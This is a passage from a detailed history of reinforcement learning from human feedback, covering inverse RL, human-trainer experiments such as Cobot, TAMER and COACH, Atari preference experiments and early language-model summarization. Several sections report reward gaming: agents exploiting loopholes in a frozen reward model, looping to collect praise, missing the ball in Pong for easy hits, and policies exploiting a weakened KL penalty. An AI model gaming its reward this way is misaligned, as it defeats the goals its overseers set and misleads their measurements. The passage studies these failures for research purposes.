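The recovered gap between keeping and replacing is exactly right for each engine, at 1.5 and 0.7. But the recovered rewards make keeping the high-mileage engine look slightly better than keeping the low-mileage one, when it is actually much worse. For an assistant, the recovered reward can show which of two answers to a prompt is better, but not whether the assistant handles one prompt better than another. An ordinary reward model has the same limit if it is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. This is a milder form of the ambiguity Ng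 and Russell described, with one unknown constant for each prompt.

The calculation is exact for a model that training has fully optimized. For any other model, it gives the reward under which that model would be optimal. That reward matches what the labelers wanted only as well as the training did.

### Is RLHF a form of inverse RL?

Lambert and colleagues attribute the near-absence of inverse RL from RLHF papers to the engineering path RLHF took. They call inverse RL "highly related to learning a reward model" and want researchers to scale it up to open-ended conversation. The citations fit their explanation, since papers stop citing inverse RL when the work moves to text.

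Rawat writes that RLHF is "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense", because its goal is to learn a reward and then train on it, not to explain observed behavior. Yet later in the same chapter, Rawat traces a line from Daniel McFadden's economic models of choice in the 1970s, through John Rust's models of repeated decisions, to Ziebart and colleagues and finally DPO. Part of the reason for the exclusion may be that Rawat leaves inverse problems to a companion survey written with Rust.

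Sun and van der Schaar (2025) take the opposite view in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. They describe writing text as a decision process in which the reward is not supplied and has to be inferred from data, and they write that "both RLHF and DPO can be viewed as IRL methods". They are not consistent either, because their table of problem types puts RLHF and DPO under preference-based RL, on a separate row from inverse RL. The rows differ in the data used, which are examples of behavior for inverse RL and preferences for preference-based RL.

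Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define inverse RL. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines it as extracting a reward from the nearly optimal behavior of an expert acting in an environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly starts from a log of decisions by someone competent, such as a helicopter pilot. RLHF does not fit these descriptions, because a labeler may be unable to do the task being judged, such as a backflip or a good summary. The two methods also have different standards of success. Sun and van der Schaar themselves say that maximizing a reward learned by inverse RL should reproduce the demonstrator's behavior, whereas a chat assistant trained with RLHF is not meant to reproduce the labeler's behavior, which is choosing between two answers.

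If inverse RL is defined more widely as any inference of a reward from choices, the first half of RLHF clearly qualifies. Rawat describes that step as fitting a standard economic choice model to the labelers' decisions, which is hard to distinguish from explaining observed behavior. The most defensible position is that fitting the reward model is an inverse problem, but RLHF as a whole is not inverse RL in Ng and Russell's sense. The results about what we can infer from choices apply under either label, because they follow from the choice formula.

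The definition matters more for the history. If inferring a goal from choices is enough, the history can start with economists in the 1970s who were not thinking about training machines. If the agent must learn from people's judgments of its own behavior, as in the minimum criterion used earlier, even Ng and Russell's work is excluded, because a demonstration is not a judgment of the agent's behavior. Inverse RL then belongs in the history as a neighboring field that faced the same statistical problem.

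### Uncertainty and human error

Leaving out inverse reinforcement learning makes it easy to forget that a robot can be unsure what people want. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to mind it crossing the rug or to just want it to be quick. If the owner minds, going around is worth 1 and crossing is worth 0. Otherwise, the values are reversed. The owner compares two clips and picks the one where the robot goes around. With rationality set to 1, the robot's belief that the owner minds rises from 50% to 73%. A second, equally informative choice raises it to 88%. The remaining 12% chance that the owner just wants it to be quick might be reason enough to ask before taking a very long detour.

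The standard RLHF recipe doesn't record how uncertain the reward estimate is. It fits one reward model, freezes it and trains the policy on its scores, whether those scores rest on thousands of clear choices or a handful of doubtful ones. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, whose disagreement gave a rough measure of uncertainty. They used that measure to choose which clips to show people, but trained the policy only on the models' average score.

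The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about how people make mistakes, but a history that goes straight from Atari to chat assistants also makes it look like a neutral way to turn votes into scores. If labelers prefer one answer 73% of the time, the formula fits equally well whether that answer scores 1 point higher and the labelers' rationality is 1, or it scores 2 points higher and their rationality is 0.5. Researchers normally fix rationality at 1. This does not affect which answer ranks first, but it sets the scale of the scores, and doubling all the scores has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty. The assumption about how careful the labelers are therefore influences how far the language model moves from its starting point.

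In the simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. When it assumed random behavior, it learned nothing, and when it assumed perfect rationality, too many goals would have led to the same path.

Setting the right level of random error does not correct mistakes that all go in one direction, such as the 2019 labelers' apparent bias toward copied sentences. Suppose a rewritten summary is really worth 0.5 more than a copied one, but the labelers unconsciously give copying a bonus of 1. They will then choose the copied summary about 62% of the time. Collecting more labels only makes the reward model more certain to rank copying higher. The choices alone cannot reveal the error, because people who truly liked copied summaries would make the same choices.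 Researchers need outside knowledge of how the labelers choose, and they can get that wrong too. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a mistaken model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

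## Experiments with human teachers in robotics and games

Since 2000, researchers have tested how people behave when they teach a machine. Trainers in these experiments praised actions the agent had not yet taken, and many stopped giving feedback once they were satisfied. They could praise or punish the same action depending on what the agent had done before. These habits affect any method that learns from human judgments, but histories centered on language models mostly omit the experiments or mention only TAMER and COACH.

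### A chat-room agent with 254 trainers

LambdaMOO was a text-based online world where users moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs to act out gestures. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) placed a software agent called Cobot in its busy Living Room and let it act unprompted every few minutes. Its nine options included bringing up sports or politics, introducing two users, remarking on how quiet the room was, starting a word game called a roll call, and staying silent. Any user could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Hugs and spankings also counted as feedback, but with less weight.

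Over five months, 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of Cobot's 63,123 actions, or about 5%. Only 15 users gave feedback 50 times or more. The most active, "User M", responded to 594 actions. This user liked roll calls so much that the policy Cobot learned for them chose roll calls 99% of the time. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random because they gave too little feedback or had no consistent preference.

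Isbell and colleagues treated the feedback as ordinary reward, so average reward would normally have risen if Cobot was learning, but it fell. They suspected that the novelty wore off, and they found that satisfied users stopped responding. User M gave less feedback as the months passed, although Cobot was by then doing what User M wanted. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was the wrong measure. They looked at Cobot's behavior instead and found that it shifted strongly toward User M's preferences when User M was in the room.

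Cobot also kept separate learned values for each user and combined the policies of whoever was present, so that a few enthusiasts could not dominate. Histories that treat Cobot only as a crude early version of RLHF leave out this safeguard, which most RLHF systems lack.

### Praise for something that hasn't happened yet

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked whether people give the kind of reward that RL algorithms expect. Eighteen people tried to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. They used the mouse to send scores between −1 and 1, either about the whole scene or about a particular object. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action.

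The instructions allowed participants to give Sophie feedback but not to tell her what to do. Even so, 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was on the shelf in front of her. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl on a shelf, so the reward could only have been a hint to pick it up. Q-learning cannot treat a reward as a hint, so it applied the reward to what Sophie had already done.

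Participants also praised more than they criticized, with 69.8% of their scores positive on average. Most gave more positive scores than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. They may have wanted to encourage her, or may have stopped criticizing because she didn't visibly react to it. Either way, a score of zero was not neutral, although the algorithm treated it that way.

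Unlike Cobot's users, these teachers gave more feedback as training went on. Thomaz and colleagues think this was because the teachers noticed that their feedback was working. The setting may also explain the difference, since participants had only one session and earned $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie baked, while Cobot's users could lose interest over five months. Later studies with modified versions of the game involved about 200 people. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, an agent designed around these teaching habits learned faster.

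### Trainers who have already thought ahead

An RL agent that loses a game has to work out which of its many moves caused the loss. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's later effects when giving feedback. For example, someone who approves of where a Tetris piece landed has taken into account its effect on the rest of the board. Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, therefore treats feedback as a label on a recent action. The agent learns to predict the label each available action would get and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards.

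People need a moment to react, which made it hard to match their feedback to the right action. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain speed, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

In Knox and Stone's TAMER experiments, nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents, using one key for approval and another for disapproval. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while an earlier automatic learner had needed 120 games to reach 50. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines but made no progress in their first 100 to 500 games. In Mountain Car, human training beat a well-tuned RL algorithm for the first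 five episodes, after which the two were about equal. TAMER learned faster, but Knox and Stone said automatic methods were better at reaching peak performance.

Some researchers still treated feedback as reward after TAMER. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) used this approach to train a simulated artificial arm. Electrodes recorded muscle signals from one able-bodied person reaching, relaxing and pulling back. The learner had to turn these signals into elbow and wrist movements. A user watched the simulated arm with the target position drawn over it and pressed keys to give a reward of 0.5 or −0.5.

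Their method was actor-critic RL, in which the actor is the policy and the critic predicts future reward. When results are better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it did. After less than ten minutes of human training, both joints stayed near their targets most of the time, including on muscle signals recorded on another day. The experiment showed that a few key presses can train a controller. Because the user could see the right answer on the screen, it did not show that an amputee could teach the controller a new movement.

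### Better than what?

An agent that treats praise as reward can learn to collect praise instead of finishing its task. Suppose a robot is three steps from a door, its trainer gives 1 for every step toward the door and 0 for any other step, and each future reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Walking straight there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26, so the robot does better by never arriving. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which agents fell into such loops. TAMER avoids this loop because it always takes whichever next step earns more approval.

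MacGlashan and colleagues objected to TAMER for a different reason. They argued that people judge an action against what the agent usually does, and tested this by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest path that avoided green ones. The workers learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the bad dogs cut across the green, the alright dogs took a detour, and the good dogs took the best path. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

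Workers whose dog had previously behaved badly gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 when the dog had always taken the detour and −10.8 when it had previously taken the best path. So whether people thought the same step deserved praise depended on the dog's earlier behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of what RL researchers call the advantage:

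advantage of an action = its long-run value − average long-run value of the agent's current behavior

Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle route has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best route, the middle one has an advantage of −5 and deserves criticism. The best route's advantage shrinks from about 10 to 0 as the agent adopts it, which would explain why Cobot's satisfied users stopped giving feedback.

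The dog experiment only partly supports this. If workers had been rating the advantage, a dog that repeated its usual detour should have scored about zero, and one that had become worse should have scored lowest. Instead, the unchanged dog had the lowest average score, though not significantly lower than that of the dog that got worse. Workers may have been annoyed that their dog wasn't improving. The result shows that feedback depends on past behavior, but the exact formula remains an assumption.

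### One "good", three different updates

The three ways of reading feedback can lead a robot to act differently after the same button press. Suppose a robot can stay still or move forward, and earlier training gave staying a score of 5 and moving a score of 3. The robot stays, and the trainer responds with +1. The learning rate is 0.6, so the first two readings move the old score 60% of the way to a new target.

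If the feedback is a reward, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The robot is still in the same situation, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the score for staying rises to 5.3. If the feedback is a label on the action, as in TAMER, the target is 1. The score for staying then falls to 2.6, below the score for moving, so the robot moves forward next time even though its trainer just approved of staying.

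COACH doesn't need to predict any feedback. It adjusts the policy directly:

change in an action's score = learning rate × feedback × (1 − probability of that action)

If the exponential rule used for taxi routes turns the scores of 5 for staying and 3 for moving into probabilities, the robot stays 88.1% of the time. The praise adds about 0.07 to the score for staying and, because there are only two actions, subtracts the same amount from the score for moving. This raises the probability of staying to 89.5%.

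| Trainer's response | Feedback as reward: score for staying | Feedback as label (TAMER): score for staying | Feedback as advantage (COACH): probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 → 5.3 | 5 → 2.6 | 88.1% → 89.5% |
| Silence | 5 → 4.7 | No change | No change |
| −1 | 5 → 4.1 | 5 → 1.4 | 88.1% → 86.5% |

Of the three learners, only the one that treats feedback as a reward lowers a behavior's score when the trainer is silent, because it expected more praise. A trainer who stops responding out of satisfaction therefore weakens the behavior they liked. TAMER ignores silence, since the trainer may have looked away or left. It also reacts fastest to criticism, and is the only one of the three certain to move after a single "bad".

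MacGlashan and colleagues produced TAMER's odd response on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot. They trained it to stay when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that TAMER added into one large number, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward. This happened partly because of how the buttons worked, since one press counted as a much smaller reward than the earlier burst.

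They also compared the methods on five behaviors, such as following the ball or shuttling between the ball and the cylinder. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed the two that combined several skills. One co-author did all the training, knew how the algorithms worked, and used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so the comparison shows more about what an expert could do with COACH than about how well it would work for an ordinary user.

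TAMER's designers, Knox and Stone, had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote in 2009 that a trainer's standards probably rise as the agent improves, and they chose a learner that could keep adjusting to new feedback, but they hadn't tested the idea. COACH has weaknesses too. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that it can learn suboptimal behavior from rewards, comments on the policy, or advantages, even though it was built for advantages. Their variant, E-COACH, provably converges with all three.

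The readings are also less separate than they look. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later version of TAMER that adds up predicted future feedback. Changing the discount factor γ from 0 in the original to nearly 1 in the later version shifts the job of accounting for an action's future effects from the trainer to the algorithm.

Comparisons avoid much of this dispute. A person will pick the detour over the bad path and the best path over the detour, without needing to know what the dog usually does, because they judge each path against the other one shown. Language-model RLHF still uses advantages, but the RL algorithm computes them from the reward model's scores, so labelers don't have to. That is a good technical reason for histories of the later method to cover TAMER and COACH only briefly, but the findings about teachers are still just as relevant to an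 assistant that learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

### Ranking whole attempts

The two preference papers of 2011 were motivated by tasks where it was hard to score each action or demonstrate the right one. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) were interested in robot swarms. An expert can see whether a swarm is doing what it should, but usually can't say what each robot must do. Their robot therefore showed the expert one attempt at a time, and the expert said whether it was better than the best so far. They tested this method on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

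*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) ranks actions instead of whole attempts. In each situation, the method tries every available action, following the current policy after each one until the task ends, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. A learner then generalizes these rankings to new situations. Both this paper and Akrour's replace numerical rewards with orderings, but only Akrour's method has a score for behavior that resembles a reward model.

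*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) scores a robot's attempts using a method from search engines. It describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spends in different situations, gives each situation a weight, and fits the weights with Ranking SVM, citing Joachims. Learning to rank had therefore entered RL by 2012, eight years before Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward modeling to it. The robot found the situations by automatically grouping its own sensor readings, so the 2012 paper relied less on hand-defined features than the 2017 comparison with Akrour's work might suggest.

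APRIL's main addition was a way to choose which attempt to show the expert next. Suppose two accounts of what the expert wants are equally likely, and the best attempt so far scores 0.6 under both. A cautious new attempt would score 0.65 under both, while a riskier one would score 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The expert can keep the old attempt if the risky one is worse, so the expected result of showing the risky one is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75. This is higher than the cautious attempt's 0.65, so APRIL shows the risky attempt even though its average score is only 0.55.

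On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, APRIL matched inverse RL after about 15 rankings. Inverse RL had started with a complete expert demonstration, whereas each ranking showed only whether APRIL's new attempt was better. But the rankings came from a fixed rule rather than a human expert. In the cancer task, the rule always ranked the treatment with the lowest final sum of tumor size and toxicity first.

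Akrour and colleagues suspected that experts like or dislike an attempt because of some part of it, and proposed learning from fragments of attempts in future work. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked for judgments of short runs in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Both runs in a pair started from the same situation, so a judge could not mistake a lucky starting point for good behavior. The 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues kept the short runs but usually did not start both from the same situation.

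### Breeding pictures and robots

People were steering programs by choosing among their outputs long before 2011. In interactive evolution, a program shows several designs, a person picks the ones they like, and the program makes altered copies of those for the next round. Richard Dawkins bred branching figures called biomorphs this way in the 1980s, and Karl Sims bred abstract images in 1991. Visitors to the website Picbreeder could start from pictures that others had evolved.

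Interactive evolution usually has no reward model, so a person must look at every generation, and their patience limits how far the search can go. Eric Brochu and co-authors reduced that burden with a tool for finding a suitable rendering of a computer image. Their program learned a score from the user's rankings and used it to choose what to show next. Akrour and colleagues describe this tool in the 2012 paper and relate their own goal to interactive optimization, so there is a documented link between selecting images and training agents from preferences.

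Interactive evolution might also move back the earliest date in the comparison of definitions above. Most of this work evolved pictures, which don't act, so it doesn't meet even the minimum requirement that an agent learns how to behave. But in 1998 Henrik Lund and co-authors had children breed controllers for Lego robots by choosing among simulated robots according to how they moved. If selection over generations counts as learning, their experiment came three years before Isbell's paper on Cobot.

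### Small tasks and simulated judges

Designers had already chosen a short list of relevant features for Knox and Stone's Tetris agents and for the TurtleBot. The Tetris agents did not receive screen images, and the TurtleBot did not have to learn to recognize a ball.

| Experiment | Who judged | Task | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isbell and colleagues, 2001 | 254 chat users | Choosing among nine social actions | Statistics on activity, mood and friendships |
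| Thomaz and colleagues, 2006 | 18 people | Baking a cake, about 10,000 possible states | A list of objects, places and actions |
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | 9 and 19 people | Tetris and Mountain Car | Measurements of the board; the car's position and speed |
| Pilarski and colleagues, 2011 | A user who could see the target | Two joints of a simulated arm | Joint angles and processed muscle signals |
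| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A fixed rule | Mountain Car and simulated cancer treatment | Two readings per task, grouped automatically |
| MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017 | One co-author | Five robot behaviors | Color filters for the ball and the cylinder |

These shortcuts let the systems learn from a few minutes of human attention, but each new task needed new engineering. Critics are right that the early systems did not scale, but the table is weaker evidence that the ideas behind them did not, because nobody had yet tried most of those ideas with deep networks.

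Simulated judges have a different weakness, because a fixed rule never gets bored, gives hints or raises its standards, as studies had found that people do. For several years, research on preferences and research on human trainers dealt with different parts of the problem. The preference papers of 2012 showed how few answers an agent needs if the answers are right, while the studies of human trainers showed how answers go wrong, but on tasks where people could respond only with numerical praise.

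### Robots after 2017

The earlier methods were soon applied to deep networks. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), published a few months after the paper by Christiano and colleagues, nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. All nine agents matched or beat their trainers' own average scores. Bowling is only one game, and an untrained person's score is a modest target, but the result weakens the view that feedback on single actions was too slow for Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied COACH's update to neural networks in Minecraft. The assumed delay in the trainer's response was 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot and just over a second in Minecraft, so even this basic setting depended on the task and the people.

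A search for "COACH" can also turn up a different method, "Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans", which appears in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019). The trainer says which way to change an action, for instance to steer further left, and the method predicts the trainer's corrections and uses that prediction to set the size of the change. This feedback is advice about what to do, so none of the three readings of "good" applies to it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews attempts to spare trainers from pressing anything by taking feedback from signals such as brain activity.

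Pilarski's line of research continued. In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) had a person control a robot and judge it at the same time, as the wearer of an artificial arm would. In *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*, Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017) worked on controllers that move a paralyzed arm by electrically stimulating its muscles. *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (2024) first trains a controller for a bionic limb on labeled muscle signals and then improves it by RL with a person in the loop. Muscle signals are commands, so such a system learns from human feedback only if the person also judges the result.

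Robotics researchers also kept using comparisons. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and co-authors asked people to compare simulated driving maneuvers, choosing each pair to rule out as many possible reward functions as they could. In 2020 Maegan Tucker and co-authors, including Yisong Yue of the original dueling-bandit paper, had people walk in a powered exoskeleton and say which gait they preferred. Only the wearer can feel whether a gait is comfortable, so a labeler watching a video could not have answered. In 2021 Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced PEBBLE, which reduces the number of comparisons a simulated robot needs by letting it explore before anyone judges it and by rescoring its old experience whenever the reward model changes. Most of their tests used a simulated teacher, as Akrour's and Wilson's had in 2012.

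By then, robot developers were also borrowing from language models. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a large pretrained model that controls robot arms for jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. It learns from its own attempts and from people who take over when it is about to fail. Training labels each action according to its advantage, which a second network estimates. COACH was designed to infer the same quantity from a trainer's button presses.

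## Experiments from Atari to instruction following

Cobot's users and TAMER's trainers responded to one action at a time. In the five experiments of the standard history, people compared results, such as two clips of a robot, two summaries of a post, or several answers to an instruction. That history, which runs from Christiano and colleagues in 2017 to Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, presents the experiments as one method applied to harder tasks. It leaves out that, from one experiment to the next, researchers also changed the model they started from, the RL algorithm, or the way they worked with the people giving judgments. Any of these changes could explain better results. Developers now combine human comparisons with feedback from AI models, automatic checks and several other stages of training.

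### Hidden scores and a backflip

Most of the 2017 work tested whether comparisons could replace a score that already existed. The robot tasks and Atari games all came with a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signal that an attempt had ended, because ending an attempt when the robot falls over would give the agent information about the task. Then they measured how much of the hidden reward the agent earned. As baselines, they trained some agents on the true reward and others on the answers of a simulated judge that always picked the clip with more reward.

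On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the simulated judge, they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to reward later. On the task with a four-legged robot, feedback from people worked better than feedback from the simulated judge. People had been asked to favor clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

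The Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and agents trained on them often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons from the simulated judge. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained by the simulated judge never matched those trained on the true score. In Qbert, the agent trained by people failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people beat one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns any points, but people rewarded it for getting closer to passing one. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

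The labelers in these tests followed set criteria rather than their own preferences. For the one-legged "Hopper" robot, they had to choose the clip in which the robot's center moved further right, and break near-ties by height. The experiments therefore show that people can convey a goal that someone else has defined.

The backflip came from a separate test on behaviors that had no reward function. The simulated Hopper robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with traffic from about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers, who were experts, gave all of this feedback themselves, so the evidence that non-experts can teach an agent comes only from tasks with known scores.

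### Demonstrations for games that preferences could not teach

The 2017 agents started from random networks. If an agent only wanders, both clips in a pair show wandering, and the person's choice between them gives little information about the goal. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by recording between three and nine episodes of each game from an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, then improved by RL on a learned reward, and the recordings stayed in its training data throughout. The short clips and the design of the reward model were almost unchanged from 2017.

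Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, comparisons alone produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They hurt performance in Enduro, because the expert played it relatively poorly. Ibarz and colleagues call the results in Enduro and Pong superhuman, but the comparison is with the game tester, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

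Most of these experiments used a simulated judge. When contractors gave the labels, they made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, and they sometimes wanted something other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball over winning points, so the agent could benefit from missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, although the game does not, and the agent became passive.

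The 2018 paper also contains a strong argument for keeping people involved during training. Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it. This didn't help significantly in any game, even though a finished model ought to make learning easier. In three games the agent found loopholes, and its predicted reward climbed while its real score collapsed. When people kept labeling, they could mark down such behavior as soon as it appeared.

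The learning algorithm also changed between 2017 and 2018, and this had little to do with human feedback. The 2017 agents learned by policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to reward. The 2018 agents used deep Q-learning, a neural-network version of the algorithm that trained Sophie to bake a cake. Without demonstrations and with roughly similar numbers of labels, the 2018 agents scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agents had scored 0, and about 3,000 in BeamRider, where the 2017 agents had scored 10,000. A history that credits every gain to better use of feedback would therefore be wrong about both games.

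### A penalty from melody writing

An Atari agent that starts from a random network has no abilities for RL to damage. Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that already wrote fluent English. They needed the KL penalty, which came from work on music, to keep RL from damaging that ability.

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues started with a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered and often repeated the same note. Rules of music theory could supply a reward, but they cover only part of what makes a tune good. In earlier projects, RL had overwritten what a network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalized the new one for moving away from it. Listeners found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than the original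 network's. In a second test, the method raised the share of chemically valid molecules produced by a network that wrote them as strings of characters. Fixed rules supplied the rewards in both tests, so the training used no human judgments.

The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to an existing policy. Jaques and colleagues maximized

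average reward / c − KL divergence from the original network

where c is a constant. Multiplying the whole expression by c does not change which network is best, and it gives

average reward − c × KL divergence from the original network

This is the average of the adjusted reward that Ziegler and colleagues used, with c in place of β. Jaques and colleagues used the penalty because hand-written rewards often cannot be fully trusted, and the same is true of a reward learned from a few thousand comparisons. They also pointed out that maximum entropy inverse RL, the method behind the taxi-route predictions, is the special case in which the original policy gives every action the same probability.

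Their paper appeared about seven months before the one by Christiano and colleagues, which has no such penalty. Stiennon and colleagues credit the penalty to the 2019 paper on dialogue by Jaques and other co-authors, but they replace Q-learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the reward. The model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which presumably scored well.

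### Copied sentences and longer summaries

Training a model to write in a particular style took little human feedback. After 5,000 judgments, labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful writing and 86% for vivid description. Collecting 20,000 judgments brought no clear gain. It also didn't matter whether people kept judging the model as it changed or judged only the original model's text. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this choice made no difference because the tasks need so little data, since a pretrained model can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples.

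Summaries were much harder to judge. With 60,000 labels, the model beat human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news. The model copied 71% of its sentences from the source on Reddit and 98% on news.

| Training | Sentences copied whole, Reddit / news | Accurate summaries out of 30, Reddit / news |
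|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| Imitation of human-written summaries, then feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

Copying made the summaries accurate, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The model trained first to imitate people wrote in its own words but often swapped names or joined facts that did not belong together. Labelers preferred the copying model in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons. They may have been following their instructions, which told them to penalize invented information and did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues also blamed hurried checking, because the instructions alone do not explain why labelers preferred copied opening sentences to summaries written by people.

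The 2019 labelers may deserve more credit, at least on news. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found that their own carefully trained labelers also preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries. In 13 of the 20 cases of strong preference they examined closely, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. These summaries were highlights from the news site, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

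Stiennon and colleagues kept PPO and the KL penalty but used larger models in the style of GPT-3 and first trained them to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They also asked labelers to compare two summaries at a time and supervised the labelers far more closely. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation.

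Part of the improvement came from length. Summaries could run from 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and models trained on feedback tended to write close to the upper limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted people's choices from the two models being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the feedback models' win rate by about five percentage points, though a larger version with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between models trained on feedback and models trained by imitation. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about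 76% of the time.

The 61% and 43% results also came from training data with different costs. Labelers spent thousands of paid hours on comparisons, while the imitation model learned from summaries that Reddit users had posted for free. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to pay people to write good summaries for a similar number of hours. The result shows that training on paid comparisons beat training on text found on the internet, but not whether it would also beat training on paid demonstrations.

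The 2020 project also stopped collecting labels continuously. In 2019, a bug in any one part of the system had stopped everything, and a careless worker's answers could already be in the reward model before anyone noticed. The researchers now planned to collect a large batch of labels, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, train the policy, and repeat. In practice, Stiennon and colleagues did not follow a systematic plan. Their breakdown of the final dataset implies that fewer than a quarter of the comparisons included a summary from a model trained with RL. Judging by the Atari results, a reward model trained this way should have been easy to exploit. The KL penalty likely helped prevent this, since the policy did exploit the reward when the researchers weakened the penalty.

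### Hired writers and ranked answers

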